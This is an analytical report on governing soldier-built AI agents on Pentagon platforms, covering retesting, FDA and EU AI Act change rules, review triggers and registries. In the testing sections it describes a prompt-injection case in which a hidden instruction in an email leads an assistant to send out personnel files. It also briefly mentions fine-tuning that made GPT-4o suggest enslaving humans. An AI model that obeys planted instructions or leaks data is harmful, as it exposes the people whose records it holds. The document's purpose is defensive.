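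The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". It would bring the retesting rules much closer to covering the kind of software that soldiers now build for themselves. Someone would still have to decide what a retest should check, because a planning tool has no obvious equivalent of a gun's safety features.

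### What the manual and the guidebook add for AI

Manual 5000.101 also covers AI outside weapons. It requires testing to continue into operations and keep pace with the model's development. If a system contains several models, testers must consider each model's results and their combined results, which addresses the problem of parts that work on their own but fail when combined.

These rules suit a changing system, but the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labeled with correct answers. Those answers make testing much simpler. A tester can count how many vehicles a program identified correctly, but can't score summaries of a maintenance record that way, because two good ones may have hardly a sentence in common. The exclusion of generative AI is not complete,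 since the manual also tells testers to plan for hallucinations, which it defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

The Department of Defense promised to update the manual once test procedures for generative AI had matured. Its guidebook on developmental testing mostly leaves the subject to later releases. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon's operational test office had still not adapted its methods to general-purpose models in August 2026, eight months after GenAI.mil opened.

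The Department of Defense's guidebook from February 2025 says rapid change is a problem because testers want to generalise from a few tests to how a system will behave in use, and every new configuration makes that less reliable. It recommends treating testing as a continuum, in which a test team joins while engineers are still designing the system, shares data with them throughout, and continues validating the system after fielding. The team also helps work out the concept of employment, meaning how units will use the system. For example, if testers know early that staff officers are likely to ask a summarising tool for rankings, they can test rankings before anyone relies on them.

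A continuum of this kind needs a team that stays with the system for years. That is realistic for a missile programme, but many soldiers' agents probably don't last a month. The guidebook treats AI that only follows rules written by people as ordinary software, which needs no new test methods, and this could reduce the work. This category includes a soldier's tool that counts working trucks by a fixed rule, even if it runs on an AI platform, but not a tool that uses a language model to judge which company is most ready.

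Practice also falls short of the written rules. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Officials told the auditors that weapons and other projects with AI did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own AI guidelines. The projects GAO surveyed included target-recognition software. All of them had official sponsors, and tools without one are unlikely to do better.

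### Testing ten tools with six configurations

Operators can change a system in so many ways that nobody could test every resulting version. Combinatorial testing, which the manual also recommends, reduces the number of tests by focusing on combinations of a few settings at a time. It relies on the idea that many faults are triggered by a combination of just two particular settings, whatever the others are.

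Suppose the battalion's maintenance assistant has acquired ten tools, each of which a user can switch on or off. That gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible configurations. But ten tools form only 45 pairs, and each pair has four settings (both on, both off, or either one on without the other), so a tester has 180 pair settings to cover. Each configuration covers 45 of them, one for each pair. The smallest set of configurations that covers all 180 has six.

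| Tool | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel files | off | on | on | on | off | off |
| Parts catalogue | off | on | on | off | on | off |
| Calendar | off | on | on | off | off | on |
| Spreadsheets | off | on | off | on | on | off |
| Translation | off | on | off | on | off | on |
| Incoming email | off | on | off | off | on | on |
| Maps | off | off | on | on | on | off |
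| Weather | off | off | on | on | off | on |
| Outgoing messages | off | off | on | off | on | on |
| Document search | off | off | off | on | on | on |

In Test 1 every tool is off, which covers the "both off" setting for all 45 pairs. Each tool is on in exactly three of the other five tests. There are ten ways to choose three tests out of five, so every tool can have a different set of three. Any two of these sets must share a test because there are only five tests, so every pair of tools is on together at least once. Because no two sets are the same, each tool in a pair is also on at least once while the other is off.

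The method can miss a fault that needs three tools. Suppose an outsider emails the battalion a message with a hidden instruction to send the personnel files to an address, and the assistant obeys. It needs incoming email to receive the instruction, the personnel files to have something to leak, and outgoing messages to leak it. The six tests include every two of these tools together, but never all three. In total, 30 of the 120 possible groups of three tools never appear together in a test. Any three tools can be on or off in eight combinations, so six tests must miss at least two combinations for every group.

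Just twelve well-chosen configurations would cover every combination of settings for any three tools. A tester with an automated test should probably run all twelve, because Li and colleagues found that individually harmless tool calls often combined into harmful sequences. The tests could still miss faults that need four tools, or that depend on the order in which the assistant uses its tools. They could also miss faults that depend on the assistant's instructions, which are written in plain English and aren't simple on/off settings.

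### How often to repeat each test

A language model can respond differently to the same request, so running each configuration once proves little. If a configuration causes a fault in 5 per cent of runs, a single run has a 95 per cent chance of missing it. The chance of missing it in *n* independent runs is 0.95ⁿ, so testers need 59 runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Testing six configurations to this standard takes 354 runs. If the fault appears in only 1 per cent of runs, each configuration needs 299 runs, and all six need 1,794.

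Those figures are for seeing a fault at least once. Regression testers often have to find out whether an existing fault has become more common, which is harder. Suppose errors appeared in 5 per cent of the assistant's summaries before a change and 10 per cent after it. By the usual statistical standards, a tester needs roughly 430 summaries from each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With 20 from each, the tester would expect one error before the change and two after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

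Computers can do this many runs overnight, but judging the results can take longer. If software can judge them, for instance by checking whether the assistant sent a message it shouldn't have, little extra work is needed. If a person has to compare each summary with the records, at five minutes each, 354 summaries take about thirty hours. A programme can pay someone to do that. A sergeant who built an agent to save an hour a week is unlikely to do it, because recovering the time would take more than six months.

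### The office that oversees operational testing

Under Directive 3000.09, one official, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, directs much of the retesting. The director's office sets testing standards and approves test plans for the largest programmes. On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to reduce its workforce and eliminate any functions that were redundant or not required by law. Kane and Chaudhry write that he cut the staff roughly in half and allowed seven days for the cuts.

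GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, examines the effects of the cuts. The office had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list in 2025. It lost many of its action officers, the staff who assess individual programmes. Those who stayed told GAO they had been given more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months, and losing secure rooms made classified work harder. They thought the cuts had raised the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings.

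There is a case for the reorganisation. The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own agencies to plan and carry out operational tests, so cutting the Pentagon's office does not in itself cancel any test. It removes some of the second opinions, which take time to produce. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. The office also gained a technical director and a team for space and strategic warfare. The officers who complained have an obvious interest in a larger staff, and the higher risk they reported is difficult to measure.

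That defence is stronger for new systems than for changed ones. A new weapon has a scheduled operational test, and people will notice if it doesn't happen. Once a system is in use, someone has to notice that an update has added an operating state or changed how the system moves between states, and then order the right test. An officer with too many programmes, some in an unfamiliar field, may well miss the change. The officers also worried that the armed services could avoid some tests by using the middle tier of acquisition, a faster purchasing route that is becoming more common.

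Kane and Chaudhry add that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its list. They give no date for that count, so it is unclear how it relates to GAO's 173. In June 2026 the office was analysing its workload and staffing in response to questions from Congress, which suggests its size may still change.

### Security approval and evidence that a tool works

Kane and Chaudhry's main criticism is that the Pentagon's authorization to operate covers only security. A capability evaluation tests whether a program does what its supplier claims, under which conditions it does so, and how it fails. They want faster security approval, with provisional approval and continuous monitoring as the norm for models that change often, but they would not relax capability evaluation at all.

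Kane and Chaudhry base their argument for faster security approval on the problem of changing configurations. A single authorization can take twelve to eighteen months, and reviewers examine a fixed version of the system. If the supplier updates the model every few months, that version is often obsolete before the reviewers finish the paperwork. In a mid-2026 survey that Kane and Chaudhry cite, none of the Pentagon decision-makers who answered reported an authorization in under six months.

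Tools that soldiers build on an approved platform inherit the platform's security approval. These tools already get the quick approval that Kane and Chaudhry want, but without the independent evaluation that was supposed to come with it.

The Pentagon often lacks such evaluations for its largest systems too. Kane and Chaudhry write that it relies on benchmarks supplied by the companies that sell the models. The latest public test result they could find for Maven, the platform that the 82nd Airborne's maintenance chief used for his readiness tools, dates from 2024. Maven identified 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts in the same evaluations. The result covers only object recognition, so it doesn't measure how well Maven's language models summarise a readiness report.

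They also doubt that anybody in the Pentagon could do the work. Its Responsible AI Office began developing clearer test procedures in spring 2026, then lost staff to a buyout scheme and an order to return to the office. Trump's June memorandum made assurance one of its four pillars but did not name an office to provide it or allocate any money for it. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee, but the Pentagon missed the deadlines for setting up all three.

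Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, and the article argues for more funding but not for slower adoption. Kane and Chaudhry call the removal of bureaucratic barriers necessary and overdue, and argue that commanders will adopt AI more readily if it has passed a test they trust. Their account of the testing office broadly agrees with GAO's.

They propose that Congress fund independent testing at universities and federally financed research centres, which would repeat their tests with each new version of a model. They admit that the methods for such testing barely exist. If somebody develops them, the centres could tell soldiers a good deal about the models their tools run on, but they could not test 100,000 agents, each with its own instructions and data.

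### Tools with no programme behind them

A sergeant's agent meets almost none of the conditions the military's procedure depends on. Nobody bought it, so it has no programme and no manager to decide in advance which changes should trigger a retest. Manual 5000.101 excludes generative AI, but even without that exclusion it probably wouldn't cover the agent, because it applies to systems that the Department of Defense acquires. The Army's low-code rules require a tool to have an owner, but they don't explicitly require the owner to test its answers.

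The agent has no fixed configuration either. Its builder can rewrite the instructions in a few minutes, a colleague can copy it and add a data source, and the platform may replace the underlying model within weeks of a new release. No tester is assigned to examine these changes. A tester who volunteered would have nothing to compare the new version with, since in most cases there were probably no earlier tests to repeat.

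The Pentagon has begun to regulate a related activity, writing software with AI's help. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September 2026. Such rules may suit a soldier who has a model write a program, but they would be hard to apply to one who builds an agent from a page of instructions, since there is no code to inspect.

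Parts of the testers' practice could still work on these platforms if the platform's owner adopted them. The owner knows which tools users can connect and has engineers and computers, so it could run the twelve configurations once for everybody and repeat them whenever a model changes. Units would then not each have to discover the same fault. A builder could keep twenty or thirty requests with known answers and try them again after every edit. This would catch serious breakage, but not a rise in errors from 5 to 10 per cent.

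## Deciding in advance which changes need a new review

Pentagon staff built 40,000 agents in Agent Designer's first week, by Google's count. Reviewing them all at two hours each would take 80,000 hours, a week's work for 2,000 full-time reviewers. The pace slowed to about 16,000 agents a week over the following month, but reviewing that many would still take 800 full-time reviewers. Neither figure includes edits to existing agents. Two hours is also a modest estimate, since checking six configurations of the maintenance assistant by hand would take about thirty hours.

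Whoever oversees these tools therefore has to decide in advance which changes trigger a review, and let the rest go ahead. The American regulator of medical devices reviews significant changes that fall outside a plan it has already approved. Under European Union law, the test is whether a change affects a system's legal compliance or its purpose. Joyce, the Army officer, would formally review soldier-built tools only once they become popular.

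### Approving changes ahead of time

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices before they go on sale, and a manufacturer that significantly changes a device normally has to apply again. In 2022 Congress gave manufacturers another option, the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without applying again.

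The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes each planned modification. The second is a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each modification, including the results it must achieve. The third is an impact assessment that compares the benefits and risks and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

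The FDA's 2024 edition, which has the same three parts, recommends a small number of specific modifications, each linked to a particular test. All must keep the device within its intended use. In one hypothetical example, the manufacturer of a program that helps doctors assess skin lesions plans to extend it to phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The manufacturer can add two smartphones once tests show equivalent performance. It has to apply again to use a heat-sensing camera or offer the program to patients.

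In another example, a manufacturer retrains a hospital monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable, and discovers that the new version can also predict instability in advance. Prediction counts as a new use even though the manufacturer didn't set out to create it. The manufacturer has to apply again before adding it to the monitor's stated uses, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

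The FDA also allows local adaptation, in which devices at different hospitals change in different ways. The plan has to describe the local conditions that would justify a change. One example in the guidance is software that recommends ventilator settings. Its manufacturer retrains it for patients with a particular disorder and updates it only at the hospitals concerned. If the manufacturer judges the results against a different standard from the one in its protocol, it has to apply again, even though the plan lists the change.

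One authorisation can cover several local versions, but the manufacturer must produce and test each one. The plan binds the manufacturer, not the hospital. A manufacturer that departs from it risks seizure of its products or a court injunction. Hospital staff should receive new labels and notices of updates, but the guidance gives them no procedure for making their own changes.

The manufacturer of Fibresolve has used such a plan. Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) compared the authorised version with a second one that also uses a patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The plan required evidence that the new version was not more than ten percentage points worse at either detecting the disease or ruling it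 out.

On scans from 300 patients, the new version detected 44.6 per cent of cases, up from 41.0, and correctly ruled out 88.0 per cent of the other patients, up from 86.6. Both gains could be due to chance, but the new version passed because the plausible range for the change in detection ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better. Some authors work for the manufacturer. The test also used the same patients as the original trial, which makes the comparison fair but shows little about how the new version would do at other hospitals.

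For any system that changes often, it matters which earlier version each update is compared with. Fibresolve's second version had to match the one the FDA authorised. If each new version only had to come within ten points of the one before it, performance could fall by almost thirty points over three updates without any version failing its test.

Other plans are in use, but not many. *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, by the consultancy Innolitics, found twelve authorisations that mentioned a plan that quarter, including one for DESKi's HeartFocus, which guides people as they take ultrasound images. Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues counted 43 plans among 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found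 28 among 168 devices in 2024 alone. That would leave only 15 for 2023 and 2025 combined, so the two teams probably counted differently.

On either count, most manufacturers don't write down their future changes, even though they employ people to deal with regulators. A sergeant is even less likely to do so. Plans also work better for scheduled retraining than for a platform that keeps adopting new models. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that a plan doesn't give blanket permission to add new uses or replace the model at will.

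### When a user becomes the provider

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between a provider, which puts an AI system on the market, and a deployer, which uses it. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, and must pass another after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose.

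Under the EU AI Act, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't need a new review, which resembles the FDA's approach. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the plan has to be.

Unlike the FDA's guidance, the Act also applies to users. In *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, datalawgy lists three ways a deployer can take on a provider's duties: putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or giving another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. In the third case, no technical change is needed.

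It can be difficult to decide which changes count as a substantial modification. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) imagines a retailer that uses an AI system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department starts using the system for internal promotions too, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification. The case is less clear if the department only adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provided. This changes who gets an interview without changing the code or training data, and Schnurr leaves open whether the retailer needs a new assessment.

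Another of Schnurr's examples concerns a hospital with four linked AI systems. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the alarm thresholds on the ward. The first system's provider releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. Because the estimates shift, the ward alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed the system that sets them. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification when judged separately.

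The problem arises most often with general-purpose chatbots. A company that uses one to build a tool for ranking CVs becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If its personnel staff ask the chatbot to summarise CVs or compare candidates, it is unclear whether the company also becomes a provider. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary deployers into providers. Apple and Microsoft, which belong to the think tank that published the paper, would benefit from a high threshold. The warning is still reasonable, because few organisations could carry out a conformity assessment whenever an employee found a new use for a chatbot.

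According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines would extend the high-risk category to linked systems and agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose. That could help with a chain of tools like the hospital's, but it concerns what a system is for and does not settle who must reassess the system after an update.

None of the Act's high-risk rules applies yet, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to delay them. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include the rule that turns deployers into providers. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military,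 defence or national security purposes, modified or not, so an army can use it as a model but is not bound by it.

### The one-third guideline

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models on which companies build other products. The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on who counts as the provider of such a model after someone modifies it. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing power as the original training.

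If a modifier doesn't know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ computing operations for models that pose systemic risks and a third of 10²³ for others, according to the law firm Freshfields.

Adding new instructions, a folder of documents or a link to a messaging system requires no training, so it doesn't count toward the threshold. Even harmful retraining can fall far below it. The computing power needed to train a given model grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text. If the original training used 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), a modifier would reach the threshold at about 5 trillion. At a generous 1,000 tokens each, the 6,000 insecure programming tasks that led GPT-4o to suggest enslaving humans would total 6 million tokens, less than 1/800,000 of the threshold.

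The Commission meant the guideline to spare people who adapt a model from the duties of the company that made it, not to identify dangerous changes. A number is easy to apply and hard to dispute, but a platform owner who used this one to trigger reviews would never review a soldier's tool.

### Waiting until a tool is popular

Joyce proposes three levels of oversight for the Army. At the first, soldiers build tools freely on approved platforms, which register each tool automatically. A tool comes up for review once soldiers are still using it after ninety days, it is one of the most popular tools on its platform, and at least two separate organisations have adopted it.

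A local data team then judges how much the tool helps the mission and whether the unit can maintain it. If the tool could be useful more widely, engineers at the Army's Combat Capabilities Development Command review it. Tools that pass move to the second level, where an Army organisation takes ownership and engineers maintain them. A few reach the third level and are used across the Army. Officials would have to look for a soldier-built tool before buying new software.

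This design takes by far the least work. Joyce doesn't specify how high a tool has to rank, but if it had to be in the top 1 per cent, only 1,030 of April's 103,000 agents could qualify. At two hours each, they would take one person about a year. The plan also deals with the problem that almost ended FalconView, because a popular tool would get a permanent owner before its inventor moved to another post.

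But usage is a poor guide to danger. A legal officer might use an agent a few times a month to prepare disciplinary cases. That agent would never rank among the most-used tools, though an error could end a soldier's career. If usage set the order of review, an agent that fills in leave forms for thousands of people would be reviewed first.

Ninety days is also a long time to leave a faulty tool in use. A tool used fifty times a day will give 4,500 answers before anyone reviews it, and if one in a thousand is seriously wrong, four or five people will have received a seriously wrong answer. The Army suspended VECTOR, the promotion-board assistant, within days, according to DefenseScoop. Under Joyce's thresholds alone, VECTOR could have stayed in use for almost three more months.

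Joyce argues that a tool has proven its worth if it survives soldiers' transfers and competition from other duties and tools. That shows people want it, but they will also keep using a tool whose errors they can't see, and they may prefer it to a more careful rival that takes longer. The thresholds also don't cover changes to a tool. If a tool passed its review on Monday and gained a connection to the personnel files on Tuesday, nothing in the proposal would require another review.

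Joyce was asking how the Army can find useful tools and sustain them, and his thresholds work well for that purpose. Treating them as a safety check too would be a mistake.

### The maintenance assistant under each rule

To see the differences, suppose the supplier of the battalion's maintenance assistant had an FDA-style plan that covered new vehicle types and new formats for repair records. For the AI Act, suppose a civilian haulage firm had the same assistant, with depots in place of the battalion's companies.

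| Change | FDA-style plan | AI Act | Joyce's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel files | Review, because the plan covers only repair records | No review, unless the summaries begin to evaluate individual mechanics | No review: one battalion uses it, about once a week |
| Messaging link | Review, because the plan doesn't mention it | Probably no review: it still summarises repairs | No review: more readers, but in the same battalion |
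| Readiness ranking | Review, because it is outside the intended use | Unclear: it ranks depots and not people, but may count against their managers | No review until another organisation adopts it and usage is high |

The FDA's approach catches all three changes on paper but might catch none in practice, because the clerk, the sergeant and the staff officer don't work for the supplier and have no reason to tell it what they did. An army could fix this by giving the unit the manufacturer's duties. The maintenance officer would then have to keep the plan and get approval for any change outside it. That is feasible for one assistant with a clear job, but not for every agent a soldier tries out for an afternoon.

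The AI Act catches so few of the changes because the original assistant was not high-risk, so it never had a conformity assessment against which to compare the changed version. Schnurr sees the same gap in general-purpose systems, which lack an assessed starting point. The haulage firm would have to notice for itself that its use had become high-risk.

### Triggers based on consequences

A more direct approach is to ask how much harm a changed tool could do. This depends mainly on what data it can reach, what it can do without a person's approval, and whose decisions it affects. The platform's settings show the first two. When someone connects the personnel files or the messaging system, the platform could hold that connection until a reviewer has looked at it, so the review would happen before the first use instead of on day ninety.

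The platform can't detect whose decisions a tool affects. For example, no setting changes when the staff officer asks for a readiness ranking. The builder, a colleague of the clerk or the sergeant, could declare the tool's purpose, but someone else later thinks of a new question. Still, a tool often gets a new purpose after it gets a new connection. A reviewer who examined the messaging link could ask what the company commanders would do with the summaries, and might learn about the ranking before anyone requested it.

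A trigger of this kind can be too sensitive. Suppose that 1 per cent of the 16,000 agents built in a typical week could do serious harm, and that a trigger catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones. It would correctly flag 144 agents and wrongly flag 1,584. Reviewing all 1,728 would occupy 86 people, and eleven out of twelve reviews would find nothing. These rates are guesses, but any trigger for a rare problem will produce mostly false alarms unless it flags very few harmless cases.

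Unnecessary reviews waste hours, and reviewers who nearly always find nothing will start to skim. Builders also have to wait. Some will give up, and others will turn to public chatbots instead. Justin Lynch of the Atlantic Council told DefenseScoop that too many restrictions or long timelines could deter people from making their own AI tools.

Flagging combinations of connections, rather than single ones, can reduce the number of alarms. The leak caused by a hidden instruction in an email, for example, needed connections to incoming email, personnel files and outgoing messages. Suppose one agent in five has each connection, independently of the others. A trigger for any of the three would flag 49 per cent of agents, or about 7,800 a week. A trigger for all three together would flag 0.8 per cent, or 128 a week, which six or seven reviewers could handle.

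The narrower trigger would not cover an agent that reads personnel files and sends messages but receives no email, even though that agent could send a soldier's medical history to the wrong person by mistake. How narrow the trigger should be depends on the data. An army might reasonably review every connection to medical records but only some connections to the parts catalogue.

A new version of the underlying model needs separate treatment because it changes every tool at once. If each review took two hours, one person would need about a hundred years to review April's 103,000 agents again. The Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of release, but according to War on the Rocks, its strategy left the method for doing this to future guidance. The platform's owner would have to run automated tests centrally and save human reviewers for the tools whose results change or whose errors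 would matter most.

### Splitting and hiding changes

People who know which changes trigger a review can find ways to avoid one, and the history of mission-planning software suggests that some will. Sandford's contract described FalconView as a simulation system so the project could skip months of procedure, and Hastert disguised his map converter as a Word document. Neither man meant any harm, but their work was urgent and the official route was slow.

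Someone can avoid a review triggered by a combination of connections by splitting a tool into two agents. One reads the personnel files and writes a summary to a shared folder. The other reads the folder and sends messages. Neither agent has the full combination, but together they do the same job. This can also happen innocently, as Schnurr's hospital shows, when people link systems that were each approved separately. A platform can counter this by tracking the data, so that the second agent counts as having access to personnel files because it reads text derived from them.

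A user can also spread a change over time. Ten small edits to the instructions may each look too minor to review, though together they give the tool a different job. The remedy, as in Fibresolve's plan, is to compare each version with the last one that passed a review rather than with the version just before it.

Providers can get around the AI Act's rules by defining the first assessment broadly. Schnurr observes that they make a strategic choice when they decide how broad to make it. A provider that lists many future changes in the first assessment will need fewer assessments later. The FDA limits this by recommending that manufacturers list only a few specific modifications, each with its own test. The AI Act gives providers more room to describe future changes vaguely.

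Joyce's thresholds would instead encourage builders to seek review. He suggests awards of up to $25,000 for soldiers whose tools save the Army a purchase, and a tool has to be popular to qualify. Encouraging review is an advantage over rules that make builders avoid it, but builders would also have a reason to inflate their usage figures and say little about a tool's errors.

How many people hide their changes probably depends most on how long a review takes. A sergeant may accept a two-hour review that ends the same day. If a review takes as long as an authorization to operate, often more than a year, the disguised Word document would seem sensible again.

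### Leaving risky parts out of the toolkit

A platform owner can avoid some reviews by making the riskiest changes impossible. Von Hippel's toolkits limit users to designs that a factory can produce, and an AI platform could limit users to designs that do little damage when they fail. For example, it could let agents read only the records their builder's unit already uses and show answers only to the person who asked, and prevent them from sending, deleting or altering anything.

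These limits have to be part of the software. A user can delete an instruction telling an agent not to send messages, and the model can fail to follow it. Fixed rules that block tool calls, like those Cartagena and Teixeira tested, avoid both problems.

Under such limits, most of the 16,000 agents a week would need no individual review, because the worst each could do is give its own user a wrong answer. Soldiers who needed an agent to do more could ask, and the request would trigger a review. If 2 per cent of the agents led to such a request, sixteen reviewers could handle all 320 within the week. The clerk's personnel files and the sergeant's messaging link would both have gone through this review.

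Having to wait for a review burdens people with unusual and urgent needs, who are also the most likely to invent something valuable. Hastert altered his converter almost daily during Operation Anaconda, and a platform that blocked new connections until a reviewer was free would have stopped him. A commander could be allowed to open a connection immediately for a few days, provided a review follows. The commander would then knowingly accept the risk, which nobody did for the maintenance assistant.

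The staff officer's ranking would still get through. It needs no new connection, and any assistant that can summarise repair records can also rank companies. A platform could block the word "rank", but the officer could ask which company has the fewest problems instead. The commander who receives the answer is best placed to catch this change. Before deciding which company to send, the commander can ask whether anyone has tested the assistant for that purpose.

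## Knowing which versions are in use and how they behave

A commander who asks whether anyone has tested a tool for a new purpose needs someone who knows how soldiers are using it. During the Gulf War, the US Army lacked that knowledge about its Patriot air defence system. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery guarding the air base there never engaged the missile because its computer was searching the wrong part of the sky.

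### The battery at Dhahran

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains the fault. After the radar picked up a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would be next and examined only that area, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the time, which the system's clock counted in tenths of a second. The computer converted this count using only 24 binary digits and lost a little precision each time. The clock would have taken about twelve days to fall one second behind, but a Scud flew at five times the speed of sound, so even a small timing error could misplace the range gate.

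| Hours since the last restart | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres |
| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres |

The system can no longer track the target once the gate has shifted by half its width, which happened after about 20 hours of running. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

The crew had not altered the system. Engineers had designed the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft, and they expected crews to run it for only a few hours in one place before moving to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in one place, and this one was left running. A test of its tracking after three hours would have been correct for that point but would not have shown how well it tracked at hour 100. A change in use can therefore invalidate a test even if the system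 is unchanged.

Little information about this use reached the developers. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders declined to attach portable ones because they feared that a recorder might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and on 11 February the Army's Patriot office received their data, which showed that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after 8 hours. Since the shift grows in proportion to time, it would reach 50 per cent after 20 hours. The office never calculated this, and its officials thought the Israeli case was unusual and assumed that other crews didn't run their batteries for 8 hours at a stretch.

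The Patriot office fixed the software quickly and released a corrected version on 16 February. Five days later it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but didn't say how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, the crew could have solved the problem by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. The Patriot office knew how fast the error grew, and the crew knew how long its battery had been running, but nobody combined the two facts. Even if the battery had tracked the Scud, it might still have missed it.

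### Practical drift

Crews often depart from the designers' assumptions without noticing. In April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook, an Army officer, blames "practical drift", the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". A unit departs from a rule that doesn't fit its work, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes normal. Paparone and Topic (2015), in *Practical drift and logistics policy*, stress that these changes are made by "good people for good reason". The danger is that other units still rely on the rule as written.

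The 1994 case shows that authorising a departure from the rules is not enough if the people it affects don't know about it. A written order required fighters to sweep the zone before any other allied aircraft entered it. As Leveson, Allen and Storey explain in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, the helicopters flew to one town so often that they had an official exception. Nobody had told the fighter pilots, who believed that no friendly helicopters were in the area. Similarly, besides recording the maintenance assistant's new messaging link in a file, the battalion would have to tell the company commanders who receive the summaries that the maintenance officer may no longer be checking them.

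### Registries and identifiers

Overseers can start with a list of the tools that exist. Joyce wants every approved Army platform to register each new tool automatically in one Army-wide registry. Each entry would list the builder, the unit, the problem the tool solves, the data it uses, how often people use it and how many active users it has. Registration should be automatic because the builders who are least careful about testing are probably also the least likely to fill in a form.

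An overseer would also want to know which model the tool runs on, what its instructions are, what it can send or delete, and how often it is wrong, but entries don't include these details. The problem stated in an entry will also go out of date once somebody uses the tool for something else.

Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten specialists at companies adopting AI agents in large numbers. Nearly all of them thought an inventory of agents had to come first. "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex," one said. Several also wanted an "agent card" for each agent, with its owner, connections, degree of autonomy and evidence that it can reach only the data it needs.

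That evidence matters because agents often run with their creator's permissions. One health care specialist described how this can expose patient records. A colleague who is allowed to see the records builds an agent and shares it, and people who are not allowed to see them can then get them by asking the agent. An Army registry that lists only the builder and the data would not reveal this problem, since both entries would be correct. The registry would also have to show whose permissions the agent uses and who else can run it.

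Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells software for this kind of oversight. They also draw on a survey of 370 executives, in which 76 per cent rated audit trails as critical or highly critical and 80 per cent said the same of automatic blocks on agents that break policy. The survey measured what executives want and didn't compare accident rates at companies with and without an inventory. Evidence that inventories prevent harm is hard to find. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) observes that registering agents is becoming common but enforcement remains disjointed.

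Each agent also needs its own identity. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68 per cent of organisations could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. If the maintenance assistant sends messages through the sergeant's account, the record will show that the sergeant sent them, and an investigator will waste time trying to find out why the sergeant did so.

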